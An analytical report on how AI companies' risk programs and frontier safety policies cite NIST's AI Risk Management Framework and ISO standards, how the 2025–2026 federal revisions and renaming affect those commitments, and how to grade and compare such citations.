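# How AI company safety programs hold up when the government standards they cite are rewritten

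## Voluntary standards and why AI companies cite them

Many companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) describe how they handle its risks by citing an outside document. In the United States that document is usually the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. Bhavin Shah, who founded and runs the AI company Moveworks, told a House Oversight Committee hearing that NIST's AI standards were "actually pretty good" and contained many recommendations "that we actually follow", News From The States reported.

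If a company says it manages AI risk in line with the national framework and the government then rewrites the framework, a statement like Shah's leaves unclear what the company still owes. Someone, perhaps a customer's lawyer or the company's own compliance officer, has to decide whether the old text or the new one applies, and the company may never have said which. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove several subjects from the AI RMF, and according to a notice above the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), a revised version is in progress.

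### How an optional document comes to bind

A voluntary standard is a published set of requirements or recommendations that no one has to follow unless a law, contract or public promise requires it. NIST does not certify companies against the AI RMF, so any force the document has comes from the laws, contracts and promises that cite it.

The simplest way to make a voluntary standard binding is to put it in a contract. If a hospital buys diagnostic software and the purchase agreement requires the vendor to follow the AI RMF, a vendor that ignores it has broken the contract. Government purchasing does the same on a larger scale. Dhiman (2026) observes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the framework as an expected baseline. Representative Ted Lieu's bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would go further and require federal agencies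 to use it. The bill covers agencies, not companies, but an agency that must use the framework would have a reason to ask its suppliers about it.

Legislatures and courts also give companies reasons to cite voluntary standards. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes a Texas law that gives companies a defense if they comply with the AI RMF or a comparable framework, and a California law that makes developers of the most advanced models disclose how far they incorporate national and international standards. Fryc also writes that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to decide what counts as reasonable care. But the two decisions Fryc quotes on the standard of care, one against a school district and one against a cruise line, date from 2000 and 2012, long before the AI RMF existed. They make it likely that a court would admit the framework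 as evidence, but don't show that any court has done so.

A company that publishes a commitment to follow a standard gives customers and investors something to hold it to, even where no contract or statute mentions the standard.

### NIST and the people who can direct it

NIST is a measurement agency, and much of its work, such as calibrating instruments, supplying reference materials and running time services, has little to do with politics. It is also part of the Department of Commerce, and so of the executive branch. Under the U.S. Code, the president appoints its director with the Senate's consent. The director is also an under secretary of commerce, reports directly to the commerce secretary and performs the duties the secretary requires. The secretary also appoints most of the staff. These provisions don't give the director a fixed term. NIST has an outside advisory body, the Visiting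 Committee on Advanced Technology, but according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Federal Position Descriptions*, the committee only makes recommendations, within national policies set by the president and Congress.

Since January 2021, federal law has required the director of NIST to develop "and periodically update" a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI, in collaboration with public and private organizations. Congress also listed terms that the framework must define, including safety, privacy, security, fairness and bias. Whoever is president, NIST cannot simply drop the subject, because the law requires this work.

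Presidents direct NIST's work through executive orders. On July 26, 2024, the agency issued four AI guidance documents. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that each followed instructions in President Biden's executive order on AI. A January 2025 copy of NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* describes the main document as "Developed in part to fulfill" the order. A 2026 copy of the same page still describes the document but omits those words. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the guidance stayed in place.

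A newer order shows how quickly an agency can carry out an instruction. On September 29, 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's topic page on AI, first published in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* and was last modified on September 30.

### What the AI RMF contains

NIST spent 18 months on the framework. It began with a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. By NIST's count, the drafts drew about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organizations. The software industry group BSA sent a chart comparing the first draft with BSA's own framework line by line, with comparable practices marked green, those needing more detail yellow, and missing ones red. Because of this process, NIST calls the result a "consensus resource"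 on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

The first half of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is about how to think about risk, which NIST treats as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be. This half also names seven characteristics that a trustworthy AI system should have:

- valid and reliable: it does what its makers intend, and keeps doing it
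- safe: it does not endanger people, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from mishaps
- accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system and about who made which decisions
- explainable and interpretable: people can understand how it works and what its outputs mean
- privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information
- fair: the organization keeps harmful bias in check

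The qualities NIST recommends for AI systems can conflict. A company may have to give up some accuracy to get a system whose outputs people can interpret, and NIST leaves it to the company to decide how much.

The second half is the Core, a set of tables that most citations of the framework refer to. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions, 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each level nested in the one before. Each subcategory describes an outcome an organization should reach.

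| Function | What the organization does | Categories | Subcategories | Example of an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles and culture | 6 | 19 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (2.3) |
| Map | Works out where a system will operate and whom it could affect | 5 | 18 | The organization determines and documents its risk tolerances (1.5) |
| Measure | Tests systems and tracks their risks | 4 | 22 | Staff evaluate fairness and bias and document the results (2.11) |
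| Manage | Ranks the risks and responds to them | 4 | 13 | Someone has the job of deactivating systems that depart from their intended use (2.4) |

The AI RMF sets no pass mark for any of its 72 outcomes. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organization is ready to bear, and it lets users choose which categories to apply. Two companies could therefore both cite the AI RMF truthfully and behave very differently. In its strictest passage, NIST writes that where a system presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until someone can manage those risks. But unless a law or regulator does so, no one outside the company decides when a risk has become unacceptable. Much of the weakness of a promise to follow the AI RMF therefore existed before any politician changed the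 text.

Two companion documents add detail to the framework. The Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory, and NIST invites organizations to borrow "as many – or as few" of them as they like. The Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It was the main one of the four documents that followed Biden's order. According to Dhiman's summary, it covers twelve risk areas and proposes more than two hundred actions, each tied to one of the framework's four functions.

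In 2023, NIST called the AI RMF a "living document" and promised to review it, with formal input from the AI community, by 2028. Companies that cited the framework could therefore expect it to change, though perhaps not for the reasons it is changing now.

### Enterprise risk programs and frontier safety frameworks

How a revision affects a company depends heavily on the kind of program it has. Most companies have an enterprise risk program, which covers risks from ordinary business use of AI, such as a lender's credit model treating some applicants unfairly or a vendor's chatbot leaking customer data. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, describes such a program in its guidance for examiners. OCC (2026) covers the use of AI in credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service, and its headings include permitted uses, human oversight,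 vendor risk and internal audit. The AI RMF fits this kind of program well. NIST advises companies to handle AI risks together with their other risks, and a draft it announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists "super intelligence" as a technology risk alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Only a handful of companies need one. It mainly addresses whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, and what the developer will do if so. The 72 subcategories are too general to address these questions precisely, and NIST develops separate guidance through CAISSI, its center for frontier AI testing and standards. In November 2026, the center asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for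 Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). "Uplift" means how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and "SI" is the new official abbreviation for AI.

A developer can have both an enterprise AI program and a frontier safety policy, since it also uses AI to screen job applicants or answer customers. A rewrite of the AI RMF might then affect dozens of places in the enterprise program but almost nothing in the frontier policy, if that policy defines its danger thresholds in the company's own words. A reader who sees "NIST" in both documents could easily miss this difference.

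### Why companies anchor, and what they come to depend on

Anchoring means defining a company commitment by citing an outside document instead of spelling it out in the company's own text. Companies have good reasons to do this, but each reason also makes them depend on something they don't control.

One reason companies cite voluntary standards is credibility. If a company writes its own safety rules, people may suspect that it wrote easy ones, whereas the AI RMF comes from NIST, a federal science agency, and went through public comment. But that credibility depends on NIST's reputation, which the company doesn't control. If customers come to see a later edition as partisan, the citation loses value even though the company has changed nothing.

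Citing a voluntary standard also saves work. NIST lets anyone repurpose parts of the Playbook for internal guidance, which spares a small firm months of drafting. For larger firms, a common reference reduces duplication as long as it doesn't change. Dhiman describes organizations that run separate tracks for the AI RMF, the European Union's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI), and so end up with duplicate controls and paperwork. NIST plans to update the Playbook once it has revised the framework, and every company that copied from the old version will then have to decide whether to adopt the new text.

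Companies also cite voluntary standards because they supply shared vocabulary. NIST distinguishes explainability (how a system works) from interpretability (what its output means in context). A vendor and an auditor with their own definitions could argue over that distinction for weeks. But shared terms cause difficulties when the government changes them. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the "super intelligence" order creates a terminology problem for governance programs without changing the legal definitions. For example, a bank that uses the term "AI" in its policies now answers to examiners whose guidance uses "SI".

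Companies often have little choice about citing the AI RMF, because buyers ask about it in their questionnaires. The buyer then also decides which edition applies. Legal protection works similarly, except that the legislature sets the terms. Colorado's original AI law required companies that deploy AI systems to run a risk program aligned with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework, and offered a legal defense in return. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026. Companies that had adopted the AI RMF because of the original law lost their reason for doing so, even though NIST had not changed the framework.

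### Which revisions count as political

Political revision means a change to a standard that officeholders order or prompt for policy reasons, whether or not it also has technical merit. People disagree about which edits count. Someone who supports the White House's 2025 instruction to delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change can argue that the framework was already political and that the deletions remove policy from it. One category of the framework's Core, Govern 3, asks organizations to prioritize workforce "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in their work on AI risk, and at the launch in 2023 Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves said he hoped the framework would advance "equity for all".

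The reply is that hundreds of organizations had the chance to object to the text in an open process, and that Congress told NIST to define fairness and bias. The statute only partly supports this reply. It names fairness and bias but not workforce diversity or the environmental impact assessments recommended in the Core. Both would have to fall under its catch-all for "other properties" of AI systems.

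The name change is easier to classify as political. The president ordered it, and Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. But whether a revision is political is a poor guide to how much of a company's commitment it changes. For most companies, the new name alters little beyond the wording of their documents, while a purely technical update to a testing method could change what their engineers do every week.

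## Reading what a company has promised

The AI RMF leaves so much to its users that a company citing it may have committed itself to nothing, or may have given its customers 72 outcomes to check. Which of these is true often depends on the verb the company used, so anyone judging a program should first copy down the exact sentence that cites the standard, with the document's title, version and date, and then grade that sentence.

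### Six grades of citation

The grades below run from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Grade | What the company claims | What an outsider can check | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | The standard exists or matters | Whether the company describes it accurately | Nothing, unless the statement is false |
| "Informed by" | Its staff took the standard into account | Which ideas they used, if the company will say | Nobody having consulted it |
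| "Aligned with" | Its program resembles the standard | Its published practices, set against the standard's headings | A practice that plainly contradicts the standard |
| Mapping to each subcategory | It has a practice for every outcome | Every row of the map, and the records behind a sample of rows | An empty row, or a practice that exists only on paper |
| Certified conformity | An outside auditor found that it meets the requirements | The certificate's issuer, edition, scope and expiry date | Claiming a certificate that has lapsed or covers something else |
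| Full adoption | The standard's text is the company's own rule | Every provision, set against what the company does | Failing to meet any provision |

A company can truthfully say its safety program is "informed by" the AI RMF if its staff read the framework once and took a single idea from it, so the claim is very hard to disprove. An outsider can ask which idea it was, but the company has not promised to answer.

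The phrase "aligned with" means more for some standards than for others. NIST lets users choose which categories of the AI RMF to apply, so a company that skipped half of them could still call its program aligned. The claim is easier to test for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, because an organization either meets its requirements or doesn't. A reader can then ask why the company wrote "aligned" instead of "certified", though it may just be waiting for an audit to finish.

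In a mapping, the company lists every subcategory and names the practice that meets it. Under Manage 2.4, for example, someone is responsible for deactivating systems that depart from their intended use, so the entry might name a duty engineer and a shutdown procedure. A customer could ask who held that job last month and whether the engineer can switch the system off without a manager's approval. If nobody held it, the company has broken its promise on that subcategory, regardless of what it did about the other 71.

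A full map can still mislead if the company filled it in from work it did for another standard. Consultants and standards bodies, including NIST, publish "crosswalks", tables that match the clauses of one document to those of another. Dhiman finds them useful but warns that they make the documents look more interchangeable than they are. ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organization's management system, while the AI RMF covers managing risk over the life of an AI system. A company that cites ISO clauses to show it meets NIST's testing outcomes may have shown only that it has a policy on testing, not that anyone tested the product it sells.

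A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 but not to the AI RMF. The ISO standard has 38 controls, and according to Dhiman a certificate typically lasts three years, with annual audits in between. When the AI developer Anthropic announced its certificate, it named the auditor, Schellman Compliance, and the board that accredits Schellman, so outsiders can check both. But a certificate covers how a company runs itself, and the standard leaves law, contract or context to determine which risks are unacceptable. A developer could follow its documented process, keep its certificate, and still release a model that many experts think too dangerous.

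Full adoption has a similar limit when the standard is the AI RMF. Under Map 1.5, an organization should determine and document its risk tolerances, so a company that documented a reckless tolerance would still meet it. The grades measure how much an outsider can hold a company to, not how safe its systems are.

### Dates, thresholds and content

To judge how far the company depends on the standard, a reader needs more than a grade. The reader also needs to know whether the company cites a specific edition of the standard, whether it states its own thresholds and actions, and whether the standard supplies what the company promises or only the terms it uses.

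A dated reference cites one fixed edition of a standard. An undated reference names the standard without an edition, or names its latest version, so what it refers to changes with each revision. ISO puts the year of the edition after a colon. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page makes a dated reference to "ISO/IEC 42001:2023", while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes an undated one to "ISO 42001". For NIST's framework, "AI RMF 1.0" or the document number NIST AI 100-1 identifies the edition. The difference starts to matter when a new edition appears, but a careful reader records the wording beforehand because a company can edit its web page afterwards.

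A risk policy gets its force from thresholds and actions. A threshold is the point at which the company treats a risk as too high, and the action is what it then does. If a company writes both in its own words, NIST cannot change the promise. OpenAI's framework, for instance, does not refer to NIST when it defines the second of three tiers for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches that tier when it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021 and defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

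OpenAI is vaguer about what it will do when a model reaches a tier. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it determines whether a model has reached a tier partly through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

Verbs matter here as much as they do in citations. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, collected excerpts from twelve developers' policies. In one excerpt in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the developer xAI introduces thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". A company that may use a threshold may also not use it. (The same document is a trap for anyone who searches a policy for "RMF". xAI calls it a *Risk Management Framework* and shortens the name to "RMF", meaning its own text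 and not NIST's.)

If an employee would still know what to do after the citation was deleted from a company's promise, the standard supplies vocabulary rather than content. The AI RMF mostly supplies vocabulary and structure, since it leaves thresholds to each organization. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting the framework to Canada, contrasts it with the EU's AI Act, which sets specific thresholds. Conformance with the AI RMF mainly establishes that a company has a process, because the company picks its own evidence for outcomes that have no pass mark. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) treats conformance with established frameworks as a defensible basis for determining compliance, which goes too far for the AI RMF.

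The AI RMF can still supply content through its list of topics. Suppose an insurer's policy requires staff to review each model "for the characteristics in the NIST framework" but never lists them. Staff would need the framework to know that the review includes privacy and harmful bias. NIST sets no threshold for either, but the insurer relies on NIST's list to determine that they must be reviewed.

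### What OpenAI and Anthropic cite

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the published framework that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires of large developers. It describes its approach as "informed by emerging national and international AI risk management standards" and names ISO 42001 and the NIST AI RMF as examples, without giving an edition of either. It also credits industry best practices and METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies.

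OpenAI's document hardly borrows NIST's vocabulary, and none of its headings follows NIST's four functions. It is organized around "systemic risk", a term from the EU's AI Act, and around risk tiers, which the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tells signatories to define. OpenAI defined the tiers itself, and the tier for novices repeats, almost word for word, a threshold in its older voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

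OpenAI makes much firmer claims about information security. It describes its security and privacy program as "aligned with ISO 27001, 27017, 27018, and 27701", a family of standards that also covers cloud services and personal data, and lists ISO 27001 certification among its safeguards. A customer could ask for that certificate, but there is no equivalent document for a claim to be "informed by" a standard.

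The law may partly explain why developers cite NIST so weakly. SB 53's disclosure duty covers national and international standards and, as the law firm Freshfields notes, industry best practices, so a developer has a reason to name some standards even if it makes little use of them. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that an earlier version of the bill did not prescribe any particular standards. California could still press for more, since *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices the state makes as it puts the law into effect. If the state asked developers to explain which parts of a standard they use, they could no longer just say that their frameworks were "informed by" it.

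Anthropic's citations are spread over several documents, and any one of them alone would give a reader the wrong impression. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which METR's index *Published company policies* lists as current, cites neither NIST nor ISO. It does use an outside benchmark for security, level SL4 on a scale from the research organization RAND, but only in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

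By contrast, Anthropic claims on its *Voluntary Commitments* page to hold a certificate for a named edition of ISO/IEC 42001, which is the strongest citation of an AI standard by either company. In October 2024, Anthropic also published plans for protecting its more capable models, including a security program "aligned with ISO 27001 standard". The plans are still on the update page for its scaling policy, where Anthropic (2026) describes them as non-binding. Because they are non-binding and promise only alignment, this citation is worth little more than a mention of the standard.

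Anthropic has a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates it to December 19, 2025, and reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail such plans. In its announcement, Anthropic describes a tiered system for evaluating models and says the scaling policy will remain voluntary. A reader checking how Anthropic addresses the law's provision on standards would therefore need to look at the compliance framework, because Anthropic didn't write the scaling policy for that purpose.

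| Document | Date | Words that cite NIST or ISO | Grade | Dated reference? | Who sets the risk thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, on AI risk | May 2026 | "informed by" standards including ISO 42001 and the NIST AI RMF | Informed by | No | OpenAI |
| The same document, on information security | May 2026 | "aligned with ISO 27001, 27017, 27018, and 27701"; "ISO 27001 certification" | Aligned with; certified for ISO 27001 | No | Not applicable |
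| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | None | None | Not applicable | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, *Voluntary Commitments* | Web page | "achieved the ISO/IEC 42001:2023 standard" | Certified | Yes | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, security plans | October 15, 2024 | "aligned with ISO 27001 standard" | Aligned with, but non-binding | No | Not applicable |

OpenAI and Anthropic cite outside standards most firmly for work that any large company does, such as securing data and assigning responsibilities. OpenAI cites them only weakly on whether a model is too dangerous to release, and Anthropic's scaling policy cites none on that question.

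### Where other developers draw the line

METR compared twelve AI developer policies in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the six other large American developers below, only NVIDIA had none.

| Developer and policy | How the developer decides that a model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.0 | "Critical Capability Levels": the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm |
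| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | How far the model would uniquely enable one of Meta's catastrophic threat scenarios |
| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Four qualitative levels, from low to critical |
| Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework* | "Critical Capability Thresholds" for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | Quantitative thresholds that xAI "may utilize" |
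| NVIDIA, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* | No capability thresholds; risk categories depend on the model's abilities, intended use and autonomy |

METR compared nine elements of these policies, but citations of outside standards were not among them. Its findings show who sets the thresholds at these six companies, but not whether a policy also mentions NIST or ISO, and they can't be used to grade such a mention. Some of the wording may have changed since. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reported in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were among the developers that had published and updated fuller frameworks by July 2026. It found that these frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority.

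The developers' thresholds resemble one another even without a common standard. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each have a threshold for a model that could help someone with a modest technical education make a known biological weapon. Anthropic lists it as one of four thresholds, OpenAI puts it in the second of three tiers, and Microsoft rates it "high", one step below the top of its scale. The developers have probably borrowed from one another and from METR, but a customer can't assume that OpenAI's "Tier 2" and Microsoft's "high" lead to the same safeguards.

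*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects critics' long-standing objections to this looseness: the thresholds are open to different readings, they vary between companies, and outsiders can't verify them. For instance, observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons in an earlier policy. Pistillo, of the safety research group Apollo Research, proposes that bodies such as ISO or NIST divide each dangerous capability into the smaller skills a model would need first. Companies would then adopt the resulting list by reference.

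This would probably make the policies easier to check, but it would also make the developers far more dependent on whoever wrote the list. At present, a change at NIST barely affects their thresholds. If they all defined "dangerous" by citing a NIST list, an administration could weaken several companies' policies by removing one capability from it, at least where the reference was undated. Developers could cite documents like CAISI's draft on measuring uplift in this way, and readers can check the next round of frontier policies for such citations.

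### How enterprise programs use NIST

Enterprise risk programs are harder to assess from outside. Much of what a company promises about its ordinary use of AI is probably in contracts, answers to customers' questionnaires and internal lists of controls, and public statements tend to be loose. The Moveworks founder told Congress that the company follows many of NIST's recommendations. That is a stronger claim than "informed by", because it is about what the company does. But he didn't identify the recommendations or the edition, so nobody could show that the company had broken one. A customer who wanted a firmer commitment would have to ask for a mapping.

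According to Dhiman, different departments handle the separate tracks that organizations run for different standards and laws. Risk and engineering teams may adopt NIST's AI RMF for their internal processes, while security and compliance teams may pursue ISO/IEC 42001 as an extension of their existing ISO 27001 work. Lawyers read the EU's AI Act separately. If this is right, a single company can depend heavily on NIST in one department and hardly at all in another. However, Dhiman drew on the standards, practitioners' analyses and academic literature rather than a sample of companies' programs, so the account makes heavy reliance on NIST plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

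A program can also depend on NIST without naming it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI systems, treats the AI RMF and ISO 42001 as foundations that two private standards turn into working controls: STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, and AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The study's comparison of the standards lists mappings to both NIST and ISO. The study discloses a conflict of interest over AIUC-1, which is a reason for caution about its view of that standard's merits, but anyone can check whether a mapping exists. Searching a vendor's policy for "NIST" is therefore not enough, and if the policy cites a private standard, the reader also has to check what that standard draws on.

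Seven of the eight large frontier developers discussed here set their own capability thresholds, as is usually expected, and the main policies of OpenAI and Anthropic refer to NIST little, if at all. The usual expectation that enterprise programs lean heavily on NIST is only partly right. These programs probably do rely on outside standards for their structure and topics, but NIST offers no certificate, so a company that wants to prove something to a customer needs a standard that does, such as ISO/IEC 42001.

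### Which programs are exposed

If NIST withdrew the AI RMF, OpenAI would need to edit one sentence of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic would not need to change its scaling policy. A software vendor with a 72-row map would have to decide whether to keep the map and explain the decision to every customer who had relied on it.

The software vendor is exposed to revisions because it promised something specific that others could check, and that doesn't mean it has the worse program. A company that says its program is "informed by" a standard has promised so little that almost any revision leaves the promise intact. A program may therefore be safe from political revision because the company wrote firm commitments of its own or because it never made any, and a reader should check which.

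At least once every 12 months, OpenAI will assess whether its framework is still adequate, and "new industry best practices and standards" are among the factors its lawyers may consider. It has promised to publish the reasons for any material change within 30 days. A new edition of the AI RMF would therefore not change the framework until OpenAI decided that it should. Outsiders can check whether the assessment leads to a published change, but not how seriously the lawyers took NIST's new text.

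For frontier policies, the developer's own revisions are a more immediate risk than changes to government standards. Anthropic put five versions of its scaling policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, while the AI RMF stayed at version 1.0. Some of the changes were minor, but version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4 revised the one for automated research. Under the newer wording, Anthropic would not treat the research threshold as crossed if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if it judged that progress would be dramatically slower without advanced AI tools. That clarification could affect Anthropic's decisions more than any edit to the AI RMF. Anthropic logs each change publicly.

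Many companies have to watch both kinds of document. A bank that builds a customer service system on a frontier model may base its own program on NIST's outline while depending on the developer's thresholds for the underlying model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that such companies can use detailed assessments of a developer's framework to understand the operational and liability risks they might inherit. The bank would need to track NIST's revisions for its own policy and the developer's changelog for the model.

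## Checking what has changed in the federal AI documents

NIST says it is revising version 1.0 of the AI RMF, but as of early December 2026 it has apparently not published a revision. Meanwhile, President Trump has repealed the order behind NIST's 2024 guidance and given AI a new official name. NIST has begun to renumber its AI documents, and the White House has finished a framework for testing frontier models but refuses to publish it.

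### The record since January 2025

President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed another order, which required agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. If an agency couldn't finish that immediately, it had to grant every available exemption in the meantime (Federal Register, 2025).

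Neither order affected AI RMF 1.0. NIST wrote the framework because a 2020 law required it, and published it nine months before Biden signed his order. The Generative AI Profile was more vulnerable because NIST wrote it in response to Biden's order, but NIST still listed it on the framework's web page in June 2026. If a company's policy cites both Executive Order 14110 and the AI RMF, only the reference to the framework is still current.

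The White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 gave the instruction to change the framework in one sentence. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy, lists it among several recommended actions under a heading about free speech and American values. The instruction includes no deadline or replacement wording, so NIST had to decide how much text counts as a "reference" to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, or to climate change.

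NIST has not yet published a revised AI Risk Management Framework. In June 2026, its main framework page included the sentence "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised." By July, NIST had added a similar notice to the framework's companion Roadmap, and an August copy of the executive summary includes a longer notice in which NIST mentions the Action Plan's instruction. None of these notices gives a date for a draft or for public comment.

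A web search for the new edition can mislead. The trade blog post *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) has a version number in its title, but it said in March that no such document had come out. It also says the four core functions "remain intact", which nobody outside NIST can know before there is a text. On September 30, NIST's newly retitled topic page still listed the framework under its old name. NIST could post a draft at any time, so checking the framework's own page is safer than relying on commentary.

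| Date | What the government did | What it means for someone citing federal documents |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Repealed Executive Order 14110 and ordered a review of work done under it | References to the order are out of date |
| June 2025 | Renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI | References to the institute are out of date |
| July 23, 2025 | Told NIST to remove three subjects from the AI RMF | Version 1.0 still stands |
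| April 7, 2026 | Released a concept note for an AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure | A new companion document is on its way |
| June 2, 2026 | Ordered classified tests and a voluntary framework for frontier models | Security agencies, not NIST, lead this work |
| June to August 2026 | Posted notices that NIST is revising AI RMF 1.0 | Undated references will move when the new edition appears |
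| August 2026 | Announced that the framework for testing frontier models was finished | Outsiders cannot read it |
| September 29, 2026 | Replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in new federal documents | Searches need both terms |
| October 2026 | Issued key practices for incidents | There is new guidance to read beside the framework |
| November 9, 2026 | Released a draft on attacks against AI systems as SP 2400-102 | Searches by the old document number will miss it |

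### How to compare two editions

A new edition's version number will give a first hint of how much has changed. Under the two-number system NIST planned in 2023, the number before the point changes only with a major revision, and the number after it tracks minor ones. NIST also promised a version control table with the date and a description of each change. That table is the place to start, but a description can be as short as "editorial updates", and a company with a 72-row map needs to see the changed wording.

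The old text may be harder to find after a revision. NIST warns that its online pages "may be updated as new versions of the document become available", so a company should save a copy of version 1.0 now and record the date. It can then compare the two texts by matching subcategories first by wording and then by number. If NIST deleted the category Govern 3 and renumbered the rest, the old Govern 4 would become Govern 3, and a comparison by number alone would show changes in every later Govern category, even if their wording stayed the same.

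Searching for the White House's exact words doesn't work well. The executive summary of version 1.0 contains no instance of "misinformation", "diversity" or "climate", but it contains "equitable" or "inequitable" three times, "sustainability" twice and "inclusive" once, and it mentions the natural environment four times. An editor could delete every listed term without changing the summary, but removing the subjects behind those terms would mean rewriting several paragraphs. It works better to search for stems such as "equit", "divers", "inclus", "sustainab" and "environment" and read each hit, since some will be irrelevant, like the summary's phrase "real or virtual environments".

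None of the Core's 72 subcategories contains "misinformation" or "climate change". The words "diversity, equity, inclusion" appear together only in the heading of Govern 3. Two subcategories mention diversity. Under Govern 3.1, a diverse team informs decisions about AI risk, and under Map 1.2, the people who establish a system's context reflect "demographic diversity" as well as broad expertise. Measure 2.11 covers fairness and bias, and Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing models.

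How much would go therefore depends on how widely NIST reads its instruction:

| How NIST reads the instruction | What it would delete or rewrite in the Core | Share of the 72 subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Only the listed phrases | The heading of Govern 3 | None |
| Workforce diversity as a subject | Also Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2 | 3% |
| Environmental effects as well | Also Measure 2.12 | 4% |
| Fairness and bias as well | Also Measure 2.11 | 6% |

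Even the broadest of these readings affects only four subcategories, though one of them, Measure 2.11, is the only one in the Core that covers evaluating fairness. NIST could edit some of the four without losing much. For example, Govern 3.1 lists demographics, disciplines, experience and expertise as kinds of diversity, so NIST could delete "demographics" and keep the rest.

Deleting all of Govern 3 because of its heading could do more damage than deleting only its diversity language. The category's second subcategory, 3.2, is about human oversight, not diversity. It asks organizations to define who is responsible for overseeing AI systems and how people and systems share the work. The White House did not ask NIST to change that provision. Anyone comparing editions should check whether 3.2 has been kept, moved or removed.

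More of the Generative AI Profile could be cut. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an anonymous reference page, lists the profile's twelve risks, and three are close to the subjects the White House wants removed: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. NIST discusses misinformation, both accidental and from organized campaigns, under information integrity. But the Action Plan names only the framework, and it is unclear whether NIST will treat the profile as part of it. If NIST leaves the profile alone, the instruction on misinformation may change very little, because the Core has no subcategory on the subject.

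NIST tags each suggested action in the profile with the risks it addresses, so a reader can filter the tables for those three tags and count the results. The total will overstate the likely loss, since many actions carry several tags and would still make sense if NIST removed one. Each action also has an identifier built from a subcategory number in the framework. If NIST renumbers the framework but not the profile, those identifiers will point to the wrong subcategories.

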